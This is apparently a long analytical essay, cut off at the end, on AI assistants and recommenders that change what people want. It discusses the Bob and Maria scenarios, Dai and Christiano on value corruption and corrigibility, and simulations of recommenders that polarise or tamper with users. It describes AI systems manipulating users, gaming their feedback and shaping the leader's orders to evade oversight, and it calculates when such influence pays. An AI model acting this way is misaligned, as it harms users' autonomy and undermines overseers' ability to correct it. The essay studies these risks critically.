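| Wants at each moment | Push, given at least three steps | Leave him alone |
| Wants at the end | Push, even with a single step | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Wants at the start | Leave him alone, but keep pushing if he began as a conspiracy theorist | Encourage him throughout |

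Carroll and colleagues think it is undesirable to encourage Derek. That verdict is debatable, as they say all such verdicts are. Some people care more about writing than about being happy and might thank a friend who made them sit down and write, but nobody could defend Charlie's assistant that way.

### What holding people to old wants might cost

Lock-in could have wider effects if most people had assistants that held them to their old values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates this with 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. A second point, which drifts over time, represents the values that would serve people best under current social conditions. People move towards this second point as they learn from experience, and they also explore at random and copy their neighbours. Each assistant keeps a running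 average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards that average.

For one person and one assistant, with steady drift and no neighbours, the distance between the person's values and the best ones settles at

(α + λ) / (λ × w) × v.

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and v is how far the best values move in each step. With the simulation's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user lags 40 steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps without any pull, so the assistant doubles it. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. With the default pull, an assistant that updates its picture five times as fast reduces the lag to 24 steps.

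The paper proves that in this simple case the combined error of person and assistant rises with every increase in α. In the full simulation, the population's utility also fell as the pull grew stronger, and it took longer to recover from sudden changes in social conditions. After one extreme change, a population with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while one with a strong pull (α = 0.5) did not recover. People in the second population kept using their assistants because the assistants still closely matched their outdated values.

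These results depend heavily on what counts as utility. In the simulation, the best values are known and adapting to them is always good, so anything that slows adaptation must do harm. If society were drifting towards something terrible, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them. The paper acknowledges that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but its model does not include such cases. The paper also calls α "alignment strength", although it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user. The results therefore apply to assistants that pull people towards their old values, not to well-aligned AI in general.

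The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull whenever the user's values are far from the best ones. In the simulation, this freed people after a sudden change, and it worked better if the assistant also updated its picture of them faster. But a real assistant would first have to know which values are best, and if it knew that, it would already know which version of Bob to listen to.

### The same numbers with a different story

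Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for another character, Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. A nudge gives her energy by the next step, while leaving her alone leaves her tired. When tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she rates being nudged at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired again.

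Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If they are right, no rule that looks only at ratings and at how actions change them can get both cases right, because it must treat them the same way. Others would say that Diana deserves her evening on the couch, but that too is a judgment about exercise and autonomy that the numbers don't include.

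Carroll and colleagues accept the obvious objection that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false, but they doubt that developers could get every such fact from people and express it in ratings. The developer of a single-purpose exercise app could decide that energetic Diana knows best, but a general assistant will face thousands of cases that nobody decided in advance.

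### What makes a change legitimate?

One way to separate Bob from Diana is to look at how the change came about. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the researcher Nora Ammann calls a change in values illegitimate if the person can't determine and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so.

Ammann applies this to an AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants to eat. The assistant could guess better if the user always wanted the same thing, so it might narrow their tastes until they only ask for a burger and fries. The user might never notice, but they would have lost a say in their tastes and the pleasure of trying new dishes.

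A commenter on the post objected that an AI could gain from changing people without making them predictable. The commenter suggested that it might do better if their values changed constantly, as long as they stayed easy to please, and added that even a company with entirely good intentions would face the problem, since it would still have to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann agreed with most of this, and attributed the pressure towards predictability partly to the economic setting in which companies use such systems.

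Bob's conversion fails Ammann's test even though it is reversible in the model, where one step without a push restores him. Only the AI can take that step, and converted Bob would never ask for it. Giving him an off switch wouldn't help much, because he wouldn't want to press it. To be able to reverse the change himself, Bob would need some continuing contact with reasons against his new beliefs and enough independence from the AI to weigh them.

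A good teacher usually passes this test. Suppose a student arrives indifferent to history and leaves caring about it a great deal. She couldn't have planned this in detail, because she didn't know what there was to care about. But she could argue with her teacher, read historians who disagree with him, or drop the class, and if he taught her well, she is now better able to do all three. It is less clear whether teaching a five-year-old passes, because she has little say in what school does to her.

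#### Past and future desires

Parfit himself uses the poet to ask whether a lost desire still gives someone a reason to act. He distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence, which a person wants fulfilled only while they still have them, from desires that aren't. A child who wants to be an astronaut probably wants it only for as long as the wish lasts, so a teacher who gets her interested in biology hasn't betrayed her earlier self.

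Other desires are meant to hold even if the person later loses them. Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who plans to give the estates he will inherit to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later begs her not to. Similarly, Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

This distinction helps with Derek. If he wants to be a poet only for as long as the desire lasts, his assistant misread him by keeping him at his desk. It doesn't help with Bob, because both of his selves have unconditional desires. Old Bob wants no conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and converted Bob wants them even if he stops believing them.

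Parfit also points out that if future desires count as much as present ones because timing alone shouldn't matter, then past desires should count equally too. Yet few people feel bound by everything they once wanted.

#### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

Asking people beforehand has a limit that the philosopher L. A. Paul describes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they value. Before such an experience, people can't work out how much they will value the life that follows. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on Paul to argue that an assistant that holds people to their present values might keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

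This explains why the history student's indifference on the first day shouldn't determine what she learns. But joining a conspiracy movement can be transformative too, and a recruiter could tell Bob that he can't judge it until he has tried it. Paul suggests that people facing such choices consider whether they want to discover who they would become. The student arguably showed that she does by enrolling, while old Bob's −100 clearly shows that he doesn't. The suggestion gives sensible answers in both cases as long as someone asks first, but an AI that changes a person through hundreds of small replies never reaches a point where asking would seem natural.

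#### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. One can try this on Bob by giving old Bob a weight of w and the converted Bobs who come after him the remaining 1 − w. Each step of pushing is then worth

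−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w.

If the AI does nothing, Bob stays as he is and each step is worth 10. Pushing him scores higher only if w, the weight given to old Bob, is below 0.45. If old and converted Bob get equal weight, the AI should leave him alone, but the margin is small, since leaving him alone scores 10 and pushing scores 0.

The result changes if Bob at every step gets equal weight. Old Bob is then one of H Bobs, so w = 1/H, which first drops below 0.45 at three steps, the same point at which the moment target began to favour pushing. Each further step that the AI keeps Bob converted adds another converted Bob to the average.

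Weighting handles the teacher case better because it gives the student's later love of history some influence over what happens to her now, without letting it cancel everything she wants today. But to prevent the result for Bob, the weights would have to depend on how a future self comes to exist. A self that an AI created to raise its own score should count for less than one that grew out of the person's own reflection, and we again need an account of legitimate change to tell the two apart.

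#### Shaping as a duty

The discussion so far assumes there is some reason to leave a person's existing wants alone. Many traditions disagree, and *Constructive Alignment* describes several. Aristotle held that moral education should train people's desires through habit. Democratic theorists think institutions should develop tolerance, fairness and civic participation. Public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking, on the view that addiction and misinformation helped produce the wish to smoke. Feminist and critical race scholars argue that under inequality, people's wishes about work, care and obedience may reflect their position rather than their free choice.

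On this view, a teacher who refused to influence children's values would be neglecting her job. It might also change how we judge Bob's case. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that follows his ratings will keep showing him conspiracy theories, while a friend might feel obliged to try something else.

But anyone who thinks other people have the wrong values can make the same argument, including whoever wants to convert old Bob. Parents, courts and voters can challenge what schools and health agencies do, which gives some protection against this. There is much less protection in a private conversation with an AI assistant. The case for shaping is also strongest where it leaves people more able to think for themselves, as good schooling does. In those cases the duty to shape and Ammann's test largely agree, even if the child had no say at the start.

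### Telling a change of mind from noise

Applying any of these accounts requires information about why someone's wants changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) shows how little of this information developers can get from people's choices alone. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and how much they drank before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these recurred twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

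The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over at most two weeks. When the same case came up again, they departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They were less consistent in cases with harder trade-offs, as were people who took more features into account. No AI was trying to influence them, so any measurement of an AI's influence has to allow for such fluctuations.

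People also changed in different ways. About half of the participants, those who gave the most consistent answers, tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later choices. But they may instead have grown tired and stopped reading everything, which would make their earlier choices the better guide. Another 153 people gave inconsistent answers and changed how much importance they gave to different features. AI models predicted this group's choices less accurately than those of the most stable group. The gap was 16 percentage points for models trained on each person's own choices and 5 points for one trained on everyone's.

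The study was short, and its participants were laypeople making decisions that affected nobody. But it still raises a problem for the start target, which needs a reliable record of what someone wanted before the AI arrived. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone won't provide one, however many a developer collects, and that people also need to give their reasons. If a participant explains that she stopped counting past drinking because she thinks it unfair to punish people for it, she has changed her mind, but another participant may make the same choices because he no longer reads that line. Reasons aren't a complete solution, since an assistant that can change what people want may also be able to give them reasons for wanting it.

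### From wants to the way they change

If a person's wants at no single time are the right ones to follow, developers could align an AI with something other than wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences change too much over time and between contexts to be the target for a general assistant. They would instead align it with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards that everyone affected helps negotiate.

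This fits how people judge teachers. A history teacher's role allows her to make students care about history but not to recruit them for her political party, and people can see the difference without calculating the students' lifetime satisfaction. A good assistant presumably wouldn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he would be pleased afterwards. Diana's case is harder because people disagree about how much a good personal trainer should nag.

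*Constructive Alignment* keeps the mathematics but applies it to how people's preferences develop. The proposed model separates a person's beliefs from their preferences, and divides the preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates what the AI does from how its designers set up the interaction, so that one can trace a change in someone's wants to either source. The AI would still try to improve a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change that person.

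One limit in the model caps the total conflict between the layers over time, measured at each step by how far a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values favor different actions. The assistant that soothed Alice would add to this total if she still valued her health while learning to want fries every night. Once she stopped valuing her health, that conflict would be gone, so a quick and thorough change might stay under the limit more easily than a slow or partial one.

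Another limit requires that the person not reject what happened to them when they look back with their final preferences. The piano student who hated her scales would probably approve. But converted Bob would approve too, because he would be judging by his converted preferences, which is also why the end target failed in his case. Since neither limit protects him, the proposal has to rely on a further limit on manipulation by the AI. Where to set that limit depends on what counts as manipulation, and converted Bob would deny that he had been manipulated.

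## Under what conditions would an imperfectly aligned AI change people?

People can point out most of an AI's errors about their values because they suffer the effects. If an AI wrongly believes someone likes coriander, for example, she will complain when it spoils her dinner. An error about what counts as wanting something, or about how wants may legitimately change, is harder to catch because the person may stop objecting once the AI has changed her. For an AI with such an error to change people, it also needs a means of doing so, and unless the change is accidental, it must gain more from changing them than from serving them as they are.

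### Taking today's answer as what someone wants

Maria, a retired teacher, wants to write a history of her village, which will take three years of archive work. Her AI assistant understands the project well, but its rule is to give her whatever she wants at the time it asks her. If the assistant keeps mentioning over the winter how few people read local history, she may say in spring that she would rather do crosswords, which it can easily supply.

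The rule is nearly right, because asking people usually works better than guessing, but the designer misunderstood the word "want". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges can be aligned in this sense, as long as it was trying to get her what she wanted. But Christiano uses "want" in an idealised sense, which he admits is hard to define. What a person wants in that sense may differ from what they would say today. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, warned him that readers would take the word in its everyday sense, to mean a person's current understanding of what they want. A developer who read it that way could build Maria's assistant and consider it aligned.

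### Leaving out wishes about how one changes

Suppose the developer gets all of Maria's ordinary wants right. She goes to church on Sundays, partly for the company. She could accept losing her faith through reading or arguing with friends, but she would hate to lose it because of how a machine arranged her week. The assistant's model of her has no way to represent that last wish. It books interviews for the book on Sunday mornings, when the older villagers are free. She falls out of the habit of going to church, finds company elsewhere, and a year later no longer minds. She is better off by every want in the assistant's model.

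Even Carroll and colleagues make this omission in their own model, where a reward R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) doesn't depend on θₜ₊₁, the person she becomes. They acknowledge that the model can represent wishes about AI influence only indirectly, and they suggest letting rewards also depend on the change from one set of wants to another. The model could then include the meta-preferences that Russell wants machines to learn.

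However, expressing Maria's wish as a penalty may not protect it. Suppose the Sunday interviews are worth 1 point a week and Maria rates losing her faith this way at −100. Without the penalty, the assistant books the interviews immediately. With the penalty, it leaves her Sundays alone if it looks one year ahead, because the interviews would earn only 52 points. If it looks two years ahead, they would earn 104 points, which is more than the penalty, so it books them. Some people would accept that trade, but if Maria means that the assistant must never cause this loss, her wish has to limit what the assistant may do, regardless of the total.

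### Arguing people into a mistaken ideal

An assistant could try to avoid both errors by working out what Maria would want if she knew all the facts and had thought everything through. Suppose it wrongly concludes that, on reflection, she would see the book as vanity and give her time to a charity instead. It argues for this honestly and patiently. She finds each argument convincing, gives up the book and thanks the assistant. The assistant then counts her agreement as evidence that it was right, although its own arguments produced that agreement. Ease was not its reason for choosing the charity, which may even be harder work for both of them.

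An online essay makes a similar case against relying on corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to help its operators notice and correct its mistakes and stay in control. The essay compares a corrigible AI to a messiah who listens to his followers' criticism, tells them openly what he intends, helps them understand themselves and never has to force anyone. He might still suggest that they all drink cyanide, and they might happily agree.

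In the essay's main story, an AI that does only what its operators would approve of saves humanity from destroying itself. About 90 per cent of people upload their minds to a virtual world and ask the AI to make it wonderful. Within a few years, they have all decided to spend eternity in blissful meditation. The AI has been open with them throughout, and they have endorsed every step. Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher asks the AI to help animals suffering in the wild. The AI concedes that the uploaded people would have wanted this if they had thought about it, but they never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of any interruption.

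The AI in this story follows approval, so it doesn't need a theory of what people would want on reflection. But the author also considers an AI that, like Maria's assistant, pursues its own model of what its operators would value after reflection, and would distrust such an AI unless there were good reason to trust how it built that model. In a harsher example from the same discussion, an AI with a suicide bomber's values wins its operator's approval at each step until the operator becomes a suicide bomber too.

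The essay's explanation for this was that an AI trained on approval would gain by turning people into yes-men. Christiano objected that such an AI can instead choose the action a person would approve of when shown it in advance, so it gains nothing from making the person more approving later. The author withdrew the claim about yes-men. Christiano also argued that an AI that selects its behaviour for its effect on the operator has already failed at corrigibility, whatever it believes about its own motives.

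Another critic noted that a corrigible messiah would stop after the first deaths if someone told him to, which removes many ordinary dangers. Developers could also limit the AI's power or confine it to a narrow field. The author accepted much of this and agreed that a corrigible AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, but remained worried about long sequences of advice. People might enthusiastically endorse each suggestion and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen.

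Christiano's point about incentives seems right, but it doesn't address this worry, because an AI can lead people astray without gaining from it. How serious this problem is depends on how well human reflection catches mistakes, which the author called a crux. Christiano asked why people with far more time and intelligence than ours would make worse decisions than we would. In the story, though, the uploaded people stopped reasoning before they considered the animals, rather than reasoning badly about them, and new technology allowed them to stop for good.

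The disagreement over whether an AI like this counts as corrigible is partly about what the word means. Dai imagines an AI that is asked to help someone survive and converts him to a religion because church members look after each other. Nothing prevents this if the person supervising the AI regards it as education. Dai would rather call that a failure of corrigibility than say a corrigible AI went wrong. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes an AI that obeys every order a leader gives but shapes which orders the leader wants to give, so checking only for disobedience would not reveal the problem.

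### Leading people beyond their own judgment

Maria's assistant could avoid all of these errors and still harm her values by changing her circumstances. Dai argues this by analogy with machine learning. An image classifier can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool it, and under distributional shift, when inputs are unlike those it was trained on. Dai sees no reason why the processes by which humans judge value should be free of similar problems. Evolution and upbringing shaped these processes for a limited range of situations, and an AI that sincerely tries to help may take people outside that range.

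Dai describes several ways an imperfectly aligned AI could change people. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, as when an ordinary person inherits a fortune or an army. It might offer pleasures that are irresistible to some parts of human motivation, such as stronger versions of today's video games and social media. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for help with a moral question.

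An AI that sincerely searches for improvements can still recommend a mistake, and a more thorough search makes this more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in a hundred happens to exploit a blind spot, so that people rate it above every sound proposal. An AI that considers ten proposals has about a 10 per cent chance of including one of these. With a hundred proposals the chance is 63 per cent, and with a thousand the AI is almost certain to include one. Because the AI recommends whatever people rate highest, it will then recommend a flawed proposal over the sound ones. Dai describes the AI as "in effect" searching for adversarial examples to human values.

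Another alignment researcher thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people have slow, explicit reasoning as well as quick reactions, and may notice when something strange is going on. This reasoning has also coped with environments very different from the one it evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai agreed that slow reasoning and quick reactions can check each other, but doubted that this would protect people from something much better at persuasion than humans. It already fails to protect them from some humans, as cults and conspiracy theories show, and motivated reasoning can push both in the same wrong direction.

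A more basic objection is that it is unclear how someone's values can be mistaken if they are the standard an AI should meet. Dai replies that a person's judgments probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations and are almost random outside it. It would be odd to treat those near-random judgments as what the person really values. The analogy partly supports this reply, though nobody knows how small the range is.

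Dai points out that what counts as irreversible depends on people's values, so even a well-meaning AI that notices the danger may struggle to avoid drastic or irreversible actions while people are still working those values out. For someone who thinks that preventing suffering is all that matters, a decade spent on anything else is an irreversible loss. The AI may then face choices it can't make without asking the person for help, and the question itself could corrupt their values. If the AI is very cautious, it may do almost nothing.

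### How much is at stake?

In a 2018 exchange of comments, Dai and Christiano tried to estimate the size of this danger. Dai thought well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as large an existential risk (a risk of permanently losing most of what the future could be worth) as badly motivated AI. Dai put each risk above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrives within 20 "subjective" years (roughly, years measured by how much happens in them).

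Christiano estimated that there was more than a one-in-three chance of clearly superhuman AI in that 20-year period, and that if it arrived, misalignment would destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 7 per cent over the period, or the 0.3 per cent a year he quoted. He thought work on how society's values change was maybe a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

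Christiano said the factor of ten between his estimate and Dai's was about the benefit of further work, not the total value at risk. He was replying to Dai, who had at first read him as expecting a loss of about 2 per cent. Research on a large danger can still bring little benefit, for instance if most people don't care how their values change. Dai drew the opposite conclusion from public indifference, because it would leave AI systems and their designers with more influence over everyone's values.

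Christiano and Dai differed less in their practical recommendations than in these numbers. Christiano was happy with about ten people working on the motives of AI for every one working on value drift. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working on motives and none on value drift, so even Christiano's ratio called for about two people to work on value drift.

Christiano gave several reasons for treating the corruption of values as a separate problem from alignment. He defined alignment in terms of an assistant's motives, so an assistant that means well can still harm its user if it knows too little about her. Learning more would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He also expected the two problems to need different techniques, and noted that values would keep changing without AI, because new technology changes them, older generations die, and economic and military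 competition favors some values over others. He found it plausible that the changes of the last few centuries, such as compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religion, had altered values without people's endorsement more than AI will.

He still thought that AI could make the problem more urgent by speeding up social change more than it speeds up our understanding of it. He gave this perhaps a 50 per cent chance while making the strongest case he could for the worry. Against that case, he suggested that people who care about drift could separate their reflection from the rest of the world. In the extreme version, a person thinks in isolation for as long as necessary, and aligned AI looks after their resources until they are ready to take control.

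Dai didn't object to studying the problems separately but feared that a narrow definition would make one of them look unimportant. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't determine priorities and said his own reason for putting alignment first was "entirely quantitative". Dai also disliked Christiano's description of the issue as society having preferences about how its values evolve. If some values are correct, as moral realists think, those preferences can be wrong too, and society could follow them exactly and still lose most of what matters.

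All these estimates are informed guesses, and neither side had data on how easily an AI could corrupt anyone's values. Christiano's distinction is useful but matters less to the person affected, since Maria loses her book whether her assistant aimed to make her like crosswords or failed to foresee that she would.

### When does changing people pay?

None of this requires the AI to gain from the change. Its objective rewards the change only if the new wants eventually make up for what it spends on producing them. Suppose that an assistant earns 6 points a step by serving someone as she is. Changing her costs it 20 points in the first step, when she resists and it gets nothing else done, but then it earns 9 points a step because her new wants are easier to satisfy. Over H steps, it earns

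serving: 6H

changing: −20 + 9(H − 1) = 9H − 29.

| Steps | Serve her | Change her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −20 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 |
| 9 | 54 | 52 |
| 10 | 60 | 61 |
| 20 | 120 | 151 |

The assistant does better by serving the person when its horizon is nine steps, but extending the horizon to ten makes changing her the better option, even though she, the assistant's abilities and its attitude to her all stay the same.

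The break-even point moves if the other numbers do:

| What is different | Changing her pays from |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 steps |
| The change costs 40 instead of 20 | 17 steps |
| The one attempt works only half the time | 19 steps |
| Serving her earns 8 a step instead of 6 | 30 steps |
| The change wears off after eight more steps | Never |

If the change wears off after eight steps, the assistant loses 20 points making it and then gains 9 points per step, for a total of 52. Nine steps of service would have earned 54. Each time the assistant repeats the change, it loses another 2 points. A long horizon therefore favours influence only if the influence lasts or takes few points to maintain.

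Greater capability could make an AI more or less likely to change people. As it gets better at persuasion, it loses fewer points by trying to change people and succeeds more often. But it also gets more points for serving them as its useful work improves, and once it gets 9 points a step from that work, it has no reason to change anyone. Which effect is larger depends on whether persuasion or useful work improves faster.

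The assistant may also be able to improve the world until it fits her existing wants. Suppose this also earns 9 points a step. If it loses 50 points in the first step, changing her is better by 30 points at every horizon. If it loses only 10, improving the world is better than changing her at every horizon, and better than carrying on as before when the horizon is seven steps or longer. So an assistant that can easily order decent food has less reason to change what someone wants than one asked to cure a disease that nobody can yet treat. The danger is greatest for wants that are hard or impossible to satisfy but that the person can be talked out of.

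All this assumes that the assistant has enough contact with the person, some knowledge of what moves her, and enough time. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a form of influence takes at least N steps, an agent with a horizon shorter than N can't carry it out in training. This limit applies to helpful influence, such as teaching someone a difficult subject, as well as to wearing down her resolve.

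Some people are also easier to influence than others. Dai notes that someone who is sure of a simple set of values can tell their own AI to block any message that might change those values. Someone who thinks they still have moral progress to make can't do this without giving up that progress, so their openness to good arguments also leaves them more exposed to bad ones.

### A theorem about long horizons

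Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the break-even argument for an AI that scores each step by what the person wants at that moment. Their theorem covers simple cases with a finite number of situations and no randomness. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old. She moves to θ_new only if the AI takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and she can never move back.

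The theorem compares long-run averages. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average reward per step that policy π earns when it starts from situation s and cognitive state θ and continues forever:

r̄(π, s, θ) = limit, as h grows, of (total reward over h steps) / h.

Let s₀ be the starting situation and s* the one just after the change. If there is some policy π, and some ε above zero, for which

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε,

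with the maximum taken over every policy π′ that never changes her, then the objective creates an influence incentive once the horizon H is long enough. In words, if the AI can eventually earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, every best policy over a long horizon will change her.

In the example above, the averages are 9 and 6, so the condition holds by 3 points. Here and in general, the AI loses a fixed number of points by reaching the right situation and making the change, while the advantage grows with every step, so the advantage must eventually exceed the loss. A loss ten times as large would only delay this.

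The condition is weak because it requires only one reachable set of wants that is easier to satisfy in the long run. Most people probably have one. But the theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, and for someone with stubborn convictions it might be longer than a lifetime. The change also doesn't always have to be permanent, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

### When the shortest horizon does the harm

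Making an AI look ahead as little as possible is not always best. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline brings a recommender system more reward now, but it disillusions the reader about the recommendations, which lowers later rewards.

Suppose a system earns 5 points for showing a trusting reader an ordinary article and 8 for showing her clickbait. After clickbait she loses trust, and from then on even the best choice earns only 2 points a step. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. One that looks two steps ahead compares 8 + 2 = 10 with 5 + 8 = 13, so it shows her the ordinary article first and plans to show clickbait next. If it makes a new two-step plan at each step, it never shows clickbait, because the same comparison always favors waiting one more step.

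The harm here comes from a horizon of only one step, and a slightly longer horizon removes it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon helps only if the damage eventually lowers the reward. If the disillusioned reader had kept clicking out of habit, a system with a ten-year horizon would have continued to mislead her.

Some earlier researchers recommended short horizons to avoid influence, while others showed that a single step can be enough to create it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these results by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible and gives a change with early drawbacks more time to become worthwhile, but it also makes the AI account for delayed harms. A form of influence can involve one or more of these effects, so no horizon is safe for every form, though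 short horizons might still be a useful precaution.

### Would AI make people more predictable?

The clickbait system gains nothing when its reader loses trust in it, since it would have received the same 8 points if she hadn't. Whether a system gains from the changes it causes is central to a disagreement between Ammann and Micah Carroll about where AI would push people's values.

Ammann expects platforms to push people towards being more predictable. The argument draws on performative power, a measure from research on digital markets of how much a firm's algorithm can change its users. A video platform with little of this power can only use what viewers have watched to predict what they will watch next. With more power, it can also steer them towards something and predict that they will watch it. Ammann argues that platforms will tend to make people's tastes simpler, more uniform or more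 polarised, because predictable viewers are worth more to advertisers. As evidence, Ammann cites studies in which recommender systems favoured content that was already popular and reduced the variety of what people saw.

Carroll, the commenter who told Ammann that an AI could gain from changing people without making them predictable, also disagreed about where the pressure to change people comes from. Carroll thought planned influence comes from training that rewards a system for later results. Most recommender systems choose whichever item is most likely to get a click now, so they can't plan to make anyone predictable next year. Clickbait may even make people harder to predict later. Carroll regarded the loss of variety as an accidental side effect, like the way television changed how people got their information.

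Which of them is right depends on what the objective measures. Suppose Maria wants one of five dishes each evening, at random, and her assistant has to order before she says which. It will guess right about one evening in five. If it persuades her to want soup every night, it will always guess right. It could instead make her equally pleased with any dish, though the one she names would still vary. An objective that measures her satisfaction would reward both changes equally, but one that counts correct guesses would reward only the first. So Ammann's argument fits systems that make money from accurate prediction, and Carroll's is the better guide to assistants that are rewarded for satisfying users.

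*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence what people do. This weakens one reason for expecting simpler tastes, because a forecaster doesn't have to simplify people to be accurate. But accuracy here means that the stated probabilities match what happens. A forecaster who gives each of Maria's five dishes a 20 per cent chance can be accurate in this sense and still be unable to tell the kitchen which one to cook. A firm that needs a definite answer would still gain if Maria always chose the soup.

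Carroll also doubted that performative power was the right tool for the broader problem, because its mathematics covers only one step. Changes in values usually take many interactions, and reinforcement learning over many steps already accounts for how people adapt to the system. Carroll expected most advanced AI to train on such multi-step objectives, and so worried more about planned influence.

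Ammann accepted the distinction but replied that how it applies depends on what we count as the optimiser. A single algorithm may optimise only for the next click while the company that runs it plans much further ahead. Suppose the company tests ten versions of its recommender and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue over a year. Each version changes people only by accident. But if one happens to give its users habits that are profitable later, the company will keep that version because of those habits, perhaps without knowing it. The algorithm then changes users as a side effect, but the company has an incentive to bring about that change. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Ammann goes further and imagines an economy so dependent on AI that it changes people's values in profitable directions even though no single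 system in it has that aim.

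## Have AI systems learned to do this?

Learning algorithms have changed what simulated users want when doing so raised the algorithms' scores. The evidence about systems in real use is weaker. Most of it concerns AI that wins people's approval without changing what they want, or AI that is only in a position to influence them.

Suppose Alice gives her assistant a thumbs-up after a conversation about fries. If months of soothing from the assistant have made her stop caring about her health, it has changed what she wants. If she still wants to be healthy, but it got the thumbs-up through flattery or a false claim about fries, it has only gamed her feedback. If she has just begun asking it what she should care about, it could later change what she wants or game her feedback, but it hasn't done either yet.

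### Recommenders and simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses simulations to study how selecting the best-performing recommenders can favour ones that influence their users. A recommender scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to make its audience more predictable. The paper calls this incentive "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, for instance because it receives no information about how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's users. The paper examines whether a new training method could reveal the incentive without changing how the recommender is scored.

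In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earned half a point more immediately, while cooperating earned one point more at the next step. Cooperation is the worrying choice here, because it stands for giving up reward now to improve the conditions under which the agent will score later, as a recommender does when it invests in changing a user. An agent that counts only its present reward should defect, and ordinary training produced agents that did.

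Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast they learn. In large populations the agents often came to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, but the selection between agents favored those that earned more reward over the long run.

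Even without selection, a simple Q-learning agent that ignored the future cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. The agent usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the benefit of having cooperated one step earlier. It wrongly credited that benefit to its current action. A developer who trains an AI on immediate reward therefore can't be sure that the AI will be short-sighted.

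The same researchers also simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic always increased a reader's interest in that topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. Recommenders with population-based training learned to predict clicks sooner. They also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. Only the change in interests is a change in what people want. If a site drives away everyone except sports fans, its audience's clicks become easier to predict, but the people who left still want what they wanted before.

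Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so some change was certain. They found that selection through population-based training increased the drift when recommenders were more than 60 per cent accurate and reduced it when accuracy was low, compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without it.

#### A recommender that polarised people first

The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, did look ahead, because it earned reward for clicks over a whole session. In each session it showed a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each time a partisan user saw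 an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule, in simplified form, from studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

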